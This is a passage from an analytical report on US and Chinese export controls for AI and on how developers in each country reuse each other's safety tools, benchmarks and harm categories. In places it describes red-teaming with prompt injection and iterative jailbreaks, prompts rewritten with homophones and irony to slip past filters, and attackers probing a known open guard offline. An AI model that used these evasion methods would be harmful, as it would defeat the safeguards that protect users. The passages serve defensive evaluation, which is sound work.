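Anthropic's foreign customers sent prompts to the models and got replies, but they had never received the weights. The department's order therefore depended on the idea that giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it.

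Most of the legal evidence is against this idea. Under the EAR, a release has to reveal technology or source code to the recipient, and a person who chats with Fable 5 sees neither its code nor its weights. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and cloud companies have relied on this advice since. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that BIS doesn't have that power yet.

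The department's best answer is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies, so access may eventually give away much of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet the EAR don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is useful only for users inside the country, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For a user in Shanghai, the simpler objection is that only the model's reply leaves the United States.

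Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a particular reply from a model could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This seems the most plausible basis for regulating what a model tells foreigners, but it would apply to individual replies, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to two whole models.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. The order lasted only another week, so the court may never rule on the main question.

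The dispute matters for safety tools that people can use only through a paid interface. A guard model's labels are not plausibly controlled technology, and under BIS's older advice a company in China can use a hosted guard without triggering an export. But the model that produces the labels is unpublished and remains subject to the EAR. If the Commerce Department returned to the reasoning in the June letter, it could require a licence for foreigners to access the model. The provider would then have to establish every user's nationality or shut the service down for everyone, as Anthropic did.

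A published guard model is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so an is-informed letter cannot restrict it. Harvard Law Review suggests that section 734.7, an exception for widely disseminated software, might have protected Anthropic too. That argument is weak for Anthropic's models, because their weights had never been released, but much stronger for a guard model on a public hub.

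Open-source test tools are only partly protected from export controls. Anyone may keep and share Petri's code, but in June a user who had chosen Fable 5 as the auditor model would have had to replace it and then check whether the new auditor gave comparable scores.

### China's controls on its own AI

China began preparing its own export controls in the first half of 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June, led by the Ministry of Commerce, in which Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. The ideas in circulation, which included an unofficial proposal from a round table of legal scholars, ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

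The government's October 16 proposal was milder than the strictest of these ideas. In Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology asked for comments by November 15 on 40 additions to China's catalogue of controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies can't export technologies in the catalogue's "prohibited" class, and need a licence to export those in the "restricted" class.

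According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft restricts any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but would still be restricted because it is in the top ten. The draft also sets thresholds for agents, such as the ability to plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks, coordinate 60 agents at once or choose among 200 outside tools, each with a minimum success rate.

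China's draft has its own "published" exclusion, which covers technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro and the released weights of Kimi K3 can therefore be exported freely, while the closed ERNIE 5.0 cannot. An American developer who has Qwen3Guard can keep using it, and Alibaba can keep distributing it.

The two countries treat new releases differently. Once an American company publishes a file, the EAR no longer applies to it, and the company has no form to fill in. Under the Chinese draft, open-sourcing a restricted technology is an export that needs a licence, although 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the licence can be automatic. In a briefing that Xinhua published the same day, the ministry's spokesperson said that such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company had reported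 them. The procedure still informs the government of each restricted release in advance and makes it easier for the government to intervene if its policy hardens.

A temporary registration scheme took effect immediately and runs until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register before it transfers a listed technology to a foreign owner, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and must name the recipient, the country and the intended use. This has not stopped open releases. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then open-sourced or licensed their technology abroad, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by an account belonging to China's state broadcaster. The broadcaster has an interest in making the scheme look painless, but the releases are easy to verify.

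China has been clearer than the United States about remote access. The ministry said that serving foreigners through an API, an app or a website is not a technology export, even if the model is restricted. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad does count as an export, though a Chinese company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence.

#### Where the draft touches safety tools

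An ordinary guard model is far below the Chinese thresholds. The largest Qwen3Guard is at 1/250 of the parameter threshold and, as with the American rule, under 2% of the computation threshold. The draft could still affect a few kinds of safety tools.

A safety tool could also fall under the draft because of its training data. The draft prohibits exporting models trained on China's "core data" and restricts exports of those trained on "important data", two categories that Chinese law uses for information bearing on national security. 玉渊谭天 notes that this applies to models of any size. A small classifier could therefore need a licence if its developer trained it on sensitive government records, for example to detect leaks or politically forbidden material.

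The controls apply more directly to tools for testing cybersecurity. The prohibited class includes AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and the restricted class includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Defenders use both. A red team may generate new malware to see whether a filter catches it, and a software company may use AI to find flaws before attackers do. A Chinese laboratory could probably open-source a new vulnerability finder under an automatic licence, but it could not lawfully export a new malware generator, even for testing defences, unless the final catalogue makes an exception. An automated auditor might also cross one of the thresholds for agents, although an ordinary audit needs far fewer than 60 agents.

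Chinese officials present the exemptions for open source as a contribution to safety. The ministry also promised automatic licences for joint research abroad and work on international standards, and extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. 玉渊谭天 argues that testing a model costs far less than training one, and that open weights let small teams worldwide improve safety tools cheaply. The American rules leave similar room for standards work by excluding EAR99 technology and software that people share while developing a standard, provided they intend to publish the result.

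## What Chinese and American developers take from each other's tools

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have tested their models with Western safety tools or datasets, and an American company has built a guard model on an Alibaba model. Developers in both countries share test sets so freely that some sets have passed between the two countries more than once. There is hardly any evidence that developers in either country use the other's tools to screen real users' messages, but companies seldom disclose their filters.

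### A ladder of uptake

A developer's "use" of a tool can range from mentioning it in a footnote to running it on every message customers send. The table orders these uses roughly by commitment and lists the kind of proof each one needs.

| Rung | What the developer does | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Mentions the tool in a paper or report | The reference itself |
| Used as a baseline | Compares its own tool with it | Scores that the developer must have measured itself |
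| Data reused | Trains or tests a model on the dataset | A description of the training or testing that names the dataset |
| Run in internal tests | Checks its own models with the tool | A technical report or system card that names the tool |
| Run in a product | Screens real traffic with it | A company statement, a licence notice or an outside audit |
| Improved and released again | Publishes a better version | Public files and an acknowledgement of the source |

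Developers can take up a tool in one way without taking it up in others. A company may run a guard model on millions of conversations without citing it. A university group may publish an improved version that nobody installs. Improved versions are the easiest kind of uptake to prove, because the files are public, and use in products is the hardest.

People close to Chinese policy evidently follow foreign work on AI security. ChinAI, an American newsletter on Chinese AI, discusses a 2025 report on AI safety governance by four people from CAICT (a government research academy), an industry alliance and two ministries, including the Ministry of Public Security. The report cites a working paper on jailbreaks from CISPA, a German research centre, and a list of ten common weaknesses in language-model software from OWASP, an international security organisation. Tencent's research institute had highlighted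 the same list. These citations don't show that any company changed its software.

### Guards as baselines

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares Alibaba's guard with seven others, all from outside China, on English text. Two are versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two are sizes of Google's ShieldGemma. The others are Nvidia's NemoGuard, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and PolyGuard-Qwen, which a group led from Carnegie Mellon University built on an older Qwen model.

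Alibaba must have run these guards itself, because it reported their scores on Think, a test its team had only just created. Think contains the written-out reasoning of AI models as well as their answers. Llama Guard 4 scored 59.3 on it and PolyGuard-Qwen scored 81.1. Alibaba's engineers therefore had working copies of Llama Guard, even though Meta gates the download.

Other comparisons are weaker evidence that developers have run each other's tools. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) presents a guard model with software for installing it in a company's systems. Wang works for OpenGuardrails.com and Li for the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. They compare their guard with the same seven and with Qwen3Guard, but the scores for the older guards exactly match Alibaba's. Llama Guard 4, for example, has 51.3 on ToxicChat and 67.8 on Aegis in both reports. Wang and Li probably copied the figures,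 which is normal practice and saves computing time. A guard can therefore appear as a baseline in a report even if the researchers never downloaded it.

American developers also compare their tools with Chinese ones. Lenin and colleagues, who built the American guard HaloGuard 2.0, took part of their list of competitors from Alibaba's report and treated Qwen3Guard-Stream as the leading open guard for checking replies as they are being generated. American developers of small guards now have Alibaba's scores to beat, as Alibaba had Meta's.

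### Datasets that crossed the Pacific

All seven English prompt tests in Alibaba's report come from outside China. The tests for replies are more mixed in origin. The table shows which English reply tests the developers of the three guards used.

| Test of replies | Origin | Qwen3Guard | OpenGuardrails | HaloGuard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | American researchers | yes | no | yes |
| XSTest | European and American researchers | yes | no | yes |
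| Aegis 2.0 | Nvidia | yes | yes | yes |
| WildGuardTest | Allen Institute for AI | yes | yes | yes |
| BeaverTails | Peking University | yes | yes | yes |
| SafeRLHF | Peking University | yes | yes | yes |
| Think | Alibaba | yes | no | no |

Two of the four tests that all three teams used come from Peking University. Both consist of English questions and answers that human annotators labeled for safety. They are the clearest example of a Chinese safety resource that Western developers routinely use.

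BeaverTails, a dataset from Beijing, took many of its questions from a public collection of red-team prompts that Anthropic had released, and added new answers and labels. Developers in Seattle later used BeaverTails and SafeRLHF to test their guard, WildGuard. Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, says it followed WildGuard's choice of English tests, which is partly why it tests its own guard on data from Beijing. Alibaba then gave BeaverTails prompts to reasoning models, had people label the results and published them as Think.

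Testing on a dataset is a much weaker form of reuse than training on it, because only training changes what a guard treats as harmful. Alibaba seems to have made Qwen3Guard's training data itself, using a borrowed method. Its account of how it collected the data doesn't name any public safety dataset. The team wrote seed prompts or collected them from sources it doesn't specify, then generated more with Self-Instruct, a method from American university researchers. Some of the replies came from DeepSeek R1. About 27% of the samples are in Chinese and 22% in English.

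Alibaba did use Western data to train a different model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. It trained this small chat model with Qwen3Guard's ratings and prompts from WildJailbreak, another Allen Institute dataset. An American collection of attacks has therefore directly shaped how a publicly downloadable Chinese model responds to them.

#### A Chinese dataset made from translations

Wang and Li also released 97,000 samples in Chinese, which they made by translating five existing datasets: ToxicChat, WildGuardMix, PolyGuard, XSTest and BeaverTails. This counts as improving data and releasing it again, with two reservations. We can infer little about the large mainland developers from a two-person team with a Hong Kong affiliation. And BeaverTails came from Peking University, so part of this transfer from the West is a Beijing dataset translated from English into Chinese.

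BeaverTails and ToxicChat forbid commercial use, but Wang and Li offer the translated collection under Apache 2.0, which allows it. A translator can't normally grant rights that the original owner withheld, so a company should find out whether commercial use is allowed before training a product on the data.

Shared data can also distort comparisons. On English replies, OpenGuardrails averages 88.5 and the largest Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, averages 80.5. Most of that lead comes from SafeRLHF, where OpenGuardrails scores 95.4 and no other guard exceeds 70.5. Without SafeRLHF, the averages are 86.1 and 83.9. A 25-point lead on one dataset suggests that the guard has learned how that dataset's annotators label replies, perhaps from related training data, rather than that it is much better at recognising harm.

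Chinese developers also rely on translation for testing. The Chinese prompt comparison in Wang and Li's paper uses only translated versions of ToxicChat, WildGuardTest and XSTest. A guard can do well on these tests and still miss slang, homophones or local scams that an English-speaking author didn't think of.

Newer datasets start with Chinese text. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes C-SafeQA, a collection of 37,660 questions and model replies in Chinese. Each record contains a reference label and the verdicts of seven automated safety judges, so a developer can see where the judges disagree without running them. The data and checksums are on Hugging Face. An American company that wants to sell a guard in Chinese-speaking markets could use C-SafeQA now, but it was published in September 2026, too recently to show whether any will.

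### What Chinese companies run on their own models

Internal testing matters more for safety than baselines do, because a bad result can delay a release or send a model back for more training. Chinese developers' disclosures show that some of them use Western tools for internal testing.

The best example is the safety evaluation in the 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer. Moonshot used Promptfoo, an open-source red-teaming program from San Francisco that writes hostile prompts and analyses the replies. The attacks ranged from plain harmful requests to prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model reads) and jailbreaks that the program refines over several attempts. Moonshot ran the same attacks on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. It had no agreement with the company behind Promptfoo, and neither the Chinese nor the American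 government was involved.

DeepSeek relied on datasets rather than a program. In the safety evaluation that accompanied its R1 paper in *Nature* in 2025, it compared R1 with foreign models on six public tests, none of them from China: SimpleSafetyTests, BBQ, Anthropic's red-team prompts, XSTest, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench. These cover social bias and excessive refusal as well as dangerous requests. DeepSeek also wrote its own test to cover risks that it had defined itself. That test has 1,120 questions, with 20 in Chinese and 20 in English for each of 28 kinds of harm.

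Alibaba used WildGuard to help evaluate Qwen3-4B-SafeRL because its own guard, Qwen3Guard, had supplied the training signal. An independent foreign guard is useful for such evaluations even to a company with an excellent guard of its own.

In its 2025 report on GLM-4.5, Z.ai used a Chinese test, SafetyBench, which consists of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions from Tsinghua University. Such questions test whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour, which is easier than avoiding it under attack.

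ByteDance has disclosed that its research team Seed plans to create a department for alignment and preparedness, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). It would reportedly be the first such department at a frontier laboratory in China, and its name echoes that of OpenAI's Preparedness team. We don't yet know which tools it will use.

#### Tencent's system card

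System cards could make this kind of evidence much more common. Tencent announced its Hy4 model on November 4, 2026, and promised to publish the weights and a system card within days. It presented cybersecurity and biological safety as priorities and said it had trained Hy4 on defensive security data. The weights and the card appeared on November 20. According to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), a Chinese news report, the card covers the methods and results of Hy4's safety evaluation and the model's known risks. The report names no open tool or outside tester.

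Tencent's system card is itself a borrowed practice. OpenAI and Anthropic made such cards a familiar part of model releases, and Tencent could copy the format by reading theirs. Borrowing a practice like this may be as useful as installing a tool, since a company that publishes its methods gives outsiders something to check. But a card counts as evidence for the ladder's internal-testing rung only for the tools it names, because a general claim to have evaluated biological risk could refer to a public dataset, a contractor or a private test.

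### Interpretability tools

Gemma Scope works only with Gemma models. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai trained their own suite, Llama Scope, and published it in October 2024, a few months after Google released Gemma Scope.

Llama Scope contains 256 autoencoders for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The model has 32 layers, and the team trained autoencoders at four positions in each layer and in two sizes, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features:

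32 layers × 4 positions × 2 sizes = 256.

The Fudan group adapted the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. The group tested whether autoencoders trained on the base model still worked on the version Meta had trained to follow instructions, and on longer texts. It also released its software for training autoencoders and inspecting their features.

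Western researchers then adopted the Chinese suite. SAELens, the open library that loads Gemma Scope, can also load Llama Scope, and the American website Neuronpedia lets visitors browse Llama Scope's features. American researchers can therefore study an American model with autoencoders from Shanghai. In 2025, the San Francisco company Goodfire published sparse autoencoders for a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1.

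These exchanges reach the top of the ladder in that both sides published working files that others use, but the files are still research tools. Chinese developers have not publicly described using Llama Scope to decide whether a model was safe to release, and the Llama model it covers is now old and small. Fudan needed open weights and published methods from abroad, not a finished safety tool.

### Western guards with Chinese parts

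HaloGuard 2.0, an American safety tool, is a modified version of a Chinese model. Its developer, Astroware AI, has its address in Delaware, and HaloGuard's lead author also has a post at an Indian university. The company started from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, and trained it to score every token of a reply.

That alone would be uptake of a Chinese language model rather than a Chinese safety tool. But Astroware also took over a rule from Qwen3Guard-Stream, which raises a flag only when two tokens in a row look harmful. Lenin and colleagues point out that a rule of this kind can't catch a harmful reply one token long. They added an alternative condition. If *p*ₜ is the guard's estimate, at token *t*, that the reply is unsafe, HaloGuard stops the reply when

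*p*ₜ ≥ 0.975, or both *p*ₜ₋₁ and *p*ₜ ≥ 0.70.

If two consecutive tokens score 0.60 and 0.98, the two-token condition isn't met because the first score is too low, but the guard still stops the reply because 0.98 is above the higher threshold. If they score 0.75 and 0.80, neither passes the higher threshold, but together they meet the two-token condition, so the guard stops the reply. Astroware published the new guard with open weights, so Alibaba can adopt the improvement.

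This is the best-documented case of a developer in one country improving a safety mechanism from the other and releasing the result. Astroware is a small company, though, and no large American developer is known to have built a released guard this way. Meinhardt and colleagues advise policymakers to base their decisions on a detailed understanding of how people deploy Chinese models. Safety tools are a good example of why, since a ban on Chinese models could also cover an American guard that few of its users think of as Chinese.

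### Use in products

There is almost no public evidence that any large commercial service in either country uses a foreign guard model. Companies have good reason to keep their choice of guard model secret, because an attacker who knows which open model protects a chatbot can download it and test attacks privately until one gets through.

DeepSeek has disclosed more than most developers. Its R1 paper describes a two-step filter for its own service. Software first checks the conversation against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, with written instructions for judging the risk, and the service can then withdraw the reply. The filter used no Western guard model, at least when DeepSeek wrote the paper, although the company did use foreign datasets to measure R1's safety.

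Other Chinese services may have made the same choice. They have to follow domestic rules on political content that Llama Guard's default categories don't cover, and Meta could refuse them access to the next version. American companies also have reasons to avoid Qwen3Guard, including the risk of a hidden backdoor or a future ban. Hugging Face, an American company, did use a Chinese model operationally during the July 2026 intrusion, but it was a general model used in an emergency.

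Some licences make it easier to see who uses a tool. Meta's recent Llama licences require anyone who offers a product or service containing a Llama model to display "Built with Llama". A service that runs Llama Guard should therefore carry the notice, although the notice doesn't show which Llama model it uses. Qwen3Guard's licence, Apache 2.0, has no such rule for companies that keep the software on their own servers, so a bank in New York could screen its chatbot with Qwen3Guard without having to tell anyone.

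Researchers could look for indirect evidence of which guard model a commercial chatbot uses. Guard models label many borderline texts differently, so a researcher could collect a few hundred that Llama Guard flags and Qwen3Guard passes, plus as many that Qwen3Guard flags and Llama Guard passes, and check which guard's labels the chatbot's refusals resemble. A match would only be suggestive, because the chatbot's main model also refuses requests on its own and the company may have retrained the guard. An audit or a disclosure rule would give a firmer answer.

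### Would Chinese companies have built the tools anyway?

Chinese developers' use of American safety tools doesn't show that publishing those tools made a difference. They might have built similar tools if Meta, Google and the Allen Institute had kept theirs private, and the evidence mostly supports this for guard models.

Chinese developers had strong reasons of their own to build guards. Since August 2023, Chinese law has required public AI services to control what their models produce, so companies there need some kind of filter whether or not foreign developers publish one. The government has kept pushing in this direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a Chinese safety framework that pairs each risk with technical countermeasures and calls for a national system of safety assessment. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that the standards committee TC260 included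 "AI safety guardrails" in its priorities for 2026. Both developments came too late to explain the first Chinese guards, but they make it likely that companies would keep building them if foreign ones were no longer available.

The timing also supports this. Tsinghua researchers published ShieldLM, a guard for Chinese and English, in February 2024, less than three months after Meta released Llama Guard, so they had probably begun before that release. The Fudan group that made Llama Scope also published work on sparse autoencoders in early 2024, before Gemma Scope existed.

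Streaming guards are close to a natural experiment, because no Western developer had released one that Alibaba could copy. Anthropic had described a classifier that scores a reply token by token but kept the weights private. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard-Stream in the same year, so withholding the weights did not prevent a Chinese company from building its own version. Anthropic's paper may have helped. If so, a description was enough, as it was for the early nuclear locks.

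The case is weaker for tests. Every English prompt test that Alibaba used was foreign, as were all six of DeepSeek's public tests, even though both companies also wrote their own. They used the foreign ones because a score means more when other developers have used the same test. Alibaba could not have used a private Chinese benchmark, however good, to show customers abroad that Qwen3Guard outperformed Llama Guard. The published tests gave Chinese companies a common basis for comparison that they could not produce alone, and Western developers got the same benefit from Peking University's data.

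Published guards also influenced the design of later ones. The Qwen team justified its "controversial" grade and its streaming version by pointing to weaknesses in existing guards, and named Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard as examples of such guards. The team would surely have built a guard without them, but it would first have had to discover some of those weaknesses in its own product.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that closely resemble earlier ones by international developers, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. These commitments and Tencent's system card came from reading what others had done, not from downloading free software.

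Moonshot's use of Promptfoo is harder for sceptics to dismiss. The company had the engineers to write its own red-teaming program but used an American one, presumably because it was free and ready to use. Without it, Moonshot might have built a substitute or published Kimi K2 with less testing. A company under pressure to release its next model quickly could easily have chosen less testing.

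## What counts as harmful in American and Chinese classifiers

The category lists of American and Chinese guard models overlap on violence, privacy and most kinds of discrimination, but differ on politics and weapons. In tests, the models' classifications match less often than the lists suggest. Llama Guard covers only part of what the Chinese government wants filtered, so a Chinese company that installs it needs other filters for the rest.

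### Two lists and what they require

Llama Guard's hazard categories come from MLCommons, whose AILuminate family of safety tests for chat systems has 12. Llama Guard 4 has 14, because Meta lists election falsehoods separately (MLCommons counts them under specialised advice) and adds a category for abusing tools that run code. Nvidia's copy of the model's documentation, *llama-guard-4-12b*, defines all 14.

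China's list has 31 risks in five groups. It comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which the standards committee TC260 released as a draft in October 2023 and in final form in February 2024. The same risks appear in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the national standard.

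| | AILuminate | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 12 | 31 |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Recommended, but supports compulsory filing |
| Keyword list | None | At least 10,000 words, updated weekly |
| Test questions | 12,000 official and 12,000 for practice | At least 2,000, updated monthly |
| Result needed | None; five grades, relative to a reference system | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
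| Refusals | No separate target | At least 95% of questions the model should refuse, at most 5% of those it should answer |

The commercial catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* lists the standard as "recommended", so it does not formally bind companies. The legal duty comes from China's 2023 measures on generative AI. But TC260 told companies to assess themselves against its 2024 document and submit the report when they file a service with the authorities. A company could use a different technical measure, which leaves room for a foreign tool, but it had to explain the choice and prove that the measure was equally effective. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated both documents, doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard while Chinese developers are competing so fiercely.

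AILuminate grades and Chinese pass marks aren't comparable because the questions differ. An AILuminate grade of "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% of answers to break the rules, while a Chinese service can pass with 10%. But MLCommons keeps its official AILuminate questions secret, while a Chinese company assembles its own question bank and could make it harder or easier.

The minimum quotas show the Chinese drafters' priorities. A question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks related to "socialist core values" or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. The first 17 risks therefore account for 850 of the 1,130 required questions, or three quarters.

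A company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, covering subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model can refuse no more than 5% of them, so a filter that blocks every question mentioning these subjects would fail.

### Where the lists overlap

| Subject | Llama Guard 4 | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Violent crimes, including terrorism | Promoting violence, terrorism or extremism |
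| Other crime | Fraud, theft, drug-making, hacking and more | No general category, except content that other laws prohibit |
| Privacy | Sensitive personal information | Privacy and personal information |
| Discrimination | Hate over race, religion, sex, sexual orientation and similar traits | Nine kinds, including regional origin, age and occupation |
| Business | Intellectual property | Intellectual property, trade secrets, business ethics, unfair competition |
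| State power | None | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image |
| Elections | False information about how or when to vote | None |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive | None |

By a rough count, 13 of the 31 Chinese risks have a clear counterpart in Llama Guard's list, but even these differ in their boundaries. The Chinese standard counts an insult aimed at people from Henan province or at taxi drivers as discrimination, but Llama Guard's protected traits do not include regional origin within a country or occupation. Llama Guard names sexual orientation and gender identity, which the Chinese standard could cover only under "other types".

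The lists also treat truth differently. Llama Guard's categories for defamation and elections apply only to false statements, while under the Chinese standard a true statement about a famine or a failed policy could still "harm the national image". The Chinese standard is stricter about accuracy in medical and financial services, where it counts grossly inaccurate content, and even unhelpful content, as a safety risk. MLCommons accepts medical advice with a suitable disclaimer and does not check whether the advice is right.

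The Chinese list omits weapons, which is surprising because the 2024 document mentioned them outside its list of 31 risks. It asked companies to watch for AI that could write malware, help create biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or copy itself. The national standard that followed has no such passage.

### An illustration with three requests

The requests below are invented, and the labels come from reading the two lists rather than from running a model.

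| Request | Under Llama Guard 4's list | Under the Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| "How can I beat up my neighbour and get away with it?" | Unsafe: violent crimes | Unsafe: promoting violence, or endangering another person's health |
| "Write a leaflet urging people to end one-party rule in China." | Safe: no category applies | Unsafe: inciting subversion of state power |
| "In general terms, why are some viruses so deadly?" | Safe: general knowledge does not enable anyone to make a weapon | Safe: no category applies |

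Small changes to the second and third requests would change some of the labels. If the second user asked how China's political system works, a Chinese service would be expected to answer. If the third user asked how to make a virus deadlier, the request would fall under Llama Guard's weapons category. A Chinese annotator would probably flag it too, as a danger to health or as content that other laws prohibit, but a company could fill its question bank without including any questions about weapons.

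### How the guards score on Chinese text

The most detailed measurements come from *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), by a group centred on Tsinghua University. The group built a guard model for Chinese, using 405,007 training examples and 51,745 test examples. The model's 31 categories match those of the national standard one for one.

The group collected about 480,000 posts from Quora, X and Weibo and had a language model without safety filters turn some of them into questions. It also obtained 46,742 real prompts from Chinese services. A model rewrote these with tricks people use to get past Chinese filters, such as replacing a word with one that sounds the same, alluding to a historical event or being ironic. Four Chinese language models then voted on whether each prompt was safe, and a DeepSeek model broke ties.

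In each round after the first, a second model rewrote prompts to make them harder to classify, and the group retrained the guard from scratch with the new prompts included. The 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 78.9 on the group's test after training on the original data alone, and 89.8 after two further rounds.

The table gives F1 scores on Chinese text. WildGuardTest is an American test that the group translated. The averages cover six sets of prompts, including the group's own, and three sets of replies.

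| Guard | CHILLGuard's test | WildGuardTest | Average, prompts | Average, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 44.5 | 77.1 | 55.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 50.7 | 61.6 | 45.0 | 62.9 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 73.8 | 83.5 | 67.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 77.4 | 73.1 | 62.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 52.4 | 70.0 | 49.6 | 59.4 |
| CHILLGuard (8B) | 89.8 | 80.3 | 77.1 | 79.2 |

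Language alone can't explain Llama Guard's low scores on the group's test. Llama Guard 3 did well on the translated American test and had the best average on Chinese replies, although it doesn't officially support Chinese. Scores for individual categories suggest that politics matters. Llama Guard 4 scored 20.6 on incitement to subvert state power and 20.3 on harm to national security or the national image, but 57.7 on terrorism and extremism, which its own list of harms covers.

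Llama Guard 4 scored only 34.5 on ethnic discrimination, which should fall under its hate category, so politics isn't the whole explanation either. The disguised wording may have kept it from detecting the discrimination, or the Chinese models that set the labels may count more kinds of content as discrimination than Meta's annotators do.

These figures have serious limitations. CHILLGuard was trained on data made in the same way as the test data, which gives it an advantage over the other guards. The labels record what Chinese language models classified as unsafe, so a low score may reflect a different standard for what is unsafe rather than error. The comparison also seems to have used each guard's default categories, so it doesn't show how Llama Guard would perform with the 31 Chinese definitions in its prompt.

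The Qwen3Guard scores are particularly doubtful. On a Chinese translation of WildGuardTest, Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the strict 8-billion-parameter version a score of 88.0 and Llama Guard 3 a score of 70.3. Yu and colleagues found 73.1 and 77.1, which reverses the order. The two teams used different translation software, but that would hardly explain a 15-point drop. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the smallest Qwen3Guard also beat the largest by 21 points on replies, which suggests that the group ran the larger model incorrectly. The wide gap between Llama Guard and CHILLGuard on Chinese political categories is believable, but the ranking of PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard is not settled.

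### Qwen3Guard's political category

One of Qwen3Guard's nine categories is "Politically Sensitive Topics". Alibaba defines it as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, when it could deceive the public or cause social harm. This definition is much narrower than the Chinese standard. Read literally, it would not cover the leaflet in the example above, which makes a demand rather than a false claim.

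It is unclear whether the model follows this definition. Alibaba tested it on an in-house Chinese dataset about politically sensitive topics. The dataset has 1,412 prompts, 862 of them labeled harmful, and 4,038 replies, half of them labeled harmful.

| Guard | Political prompts | Political replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 18.9 | 22.9 |
| PolyGuard | 48.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 72.3 | 85.3 |
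| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 88.6 | 90.4 |

A guard that flagged every prompt in this collection would catch all the harmful ones, and 61% of its flags would be correct, for an F1 score of 75.8. Only strict mode scores higher on prompts. Llama Guard 4 scored 18.9, which means it caught roughly one harmful prompt in ten.

These scores show that Qwen3Guard learned a political standard that Llama Guard lacks, but not what that standard is. Llama Guard has no general category for political falsehoods, so it would score badly whether the items labeled harmful were invented atrocities or accurate criticism of the government. Anyone could test this by giving Qwen3Guard pairs of true and false statements about the same events, in both languages. If it flagged the true statements as well, it would be applying a broader rule than the published one.

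Much less is known about its behaviour in English. Alibaba reports no English test of political content. It tested whether the guard assigns harmful items to the right category, using prompts and replies from mostly English datasets, and found good results for every category except copyright. But all the items were unsafe, so the test doesn't measure how often the guard flags harmless political discussion.

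An American company that adopts Qwen3Guard can partly protect itself by having its software ignore flags in the political category, since the guard outputs a category with each unsafe label. This would not help if the guard put political text under "Unethical Acts", a broad category that includes extremism and offensive language.

### Add a layer, retrain or replace

A Chinese company can't meet its obligations with Llama Guard alone. Under the national standard, it needs classifiers or similar tools to filter its training data, check test answers and screen what users type. The 2024 document requires the classifiers used for the first two tasks to cover all 31 risks.

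A company can't pass the 90% test by using a guard model, Chinese or American, to block bad answers. The Standardization Administration of China defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so the main model has to produce acceptable answers without a guard. A guard can still help by supplying the training signal, as Qwen3Guard did for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

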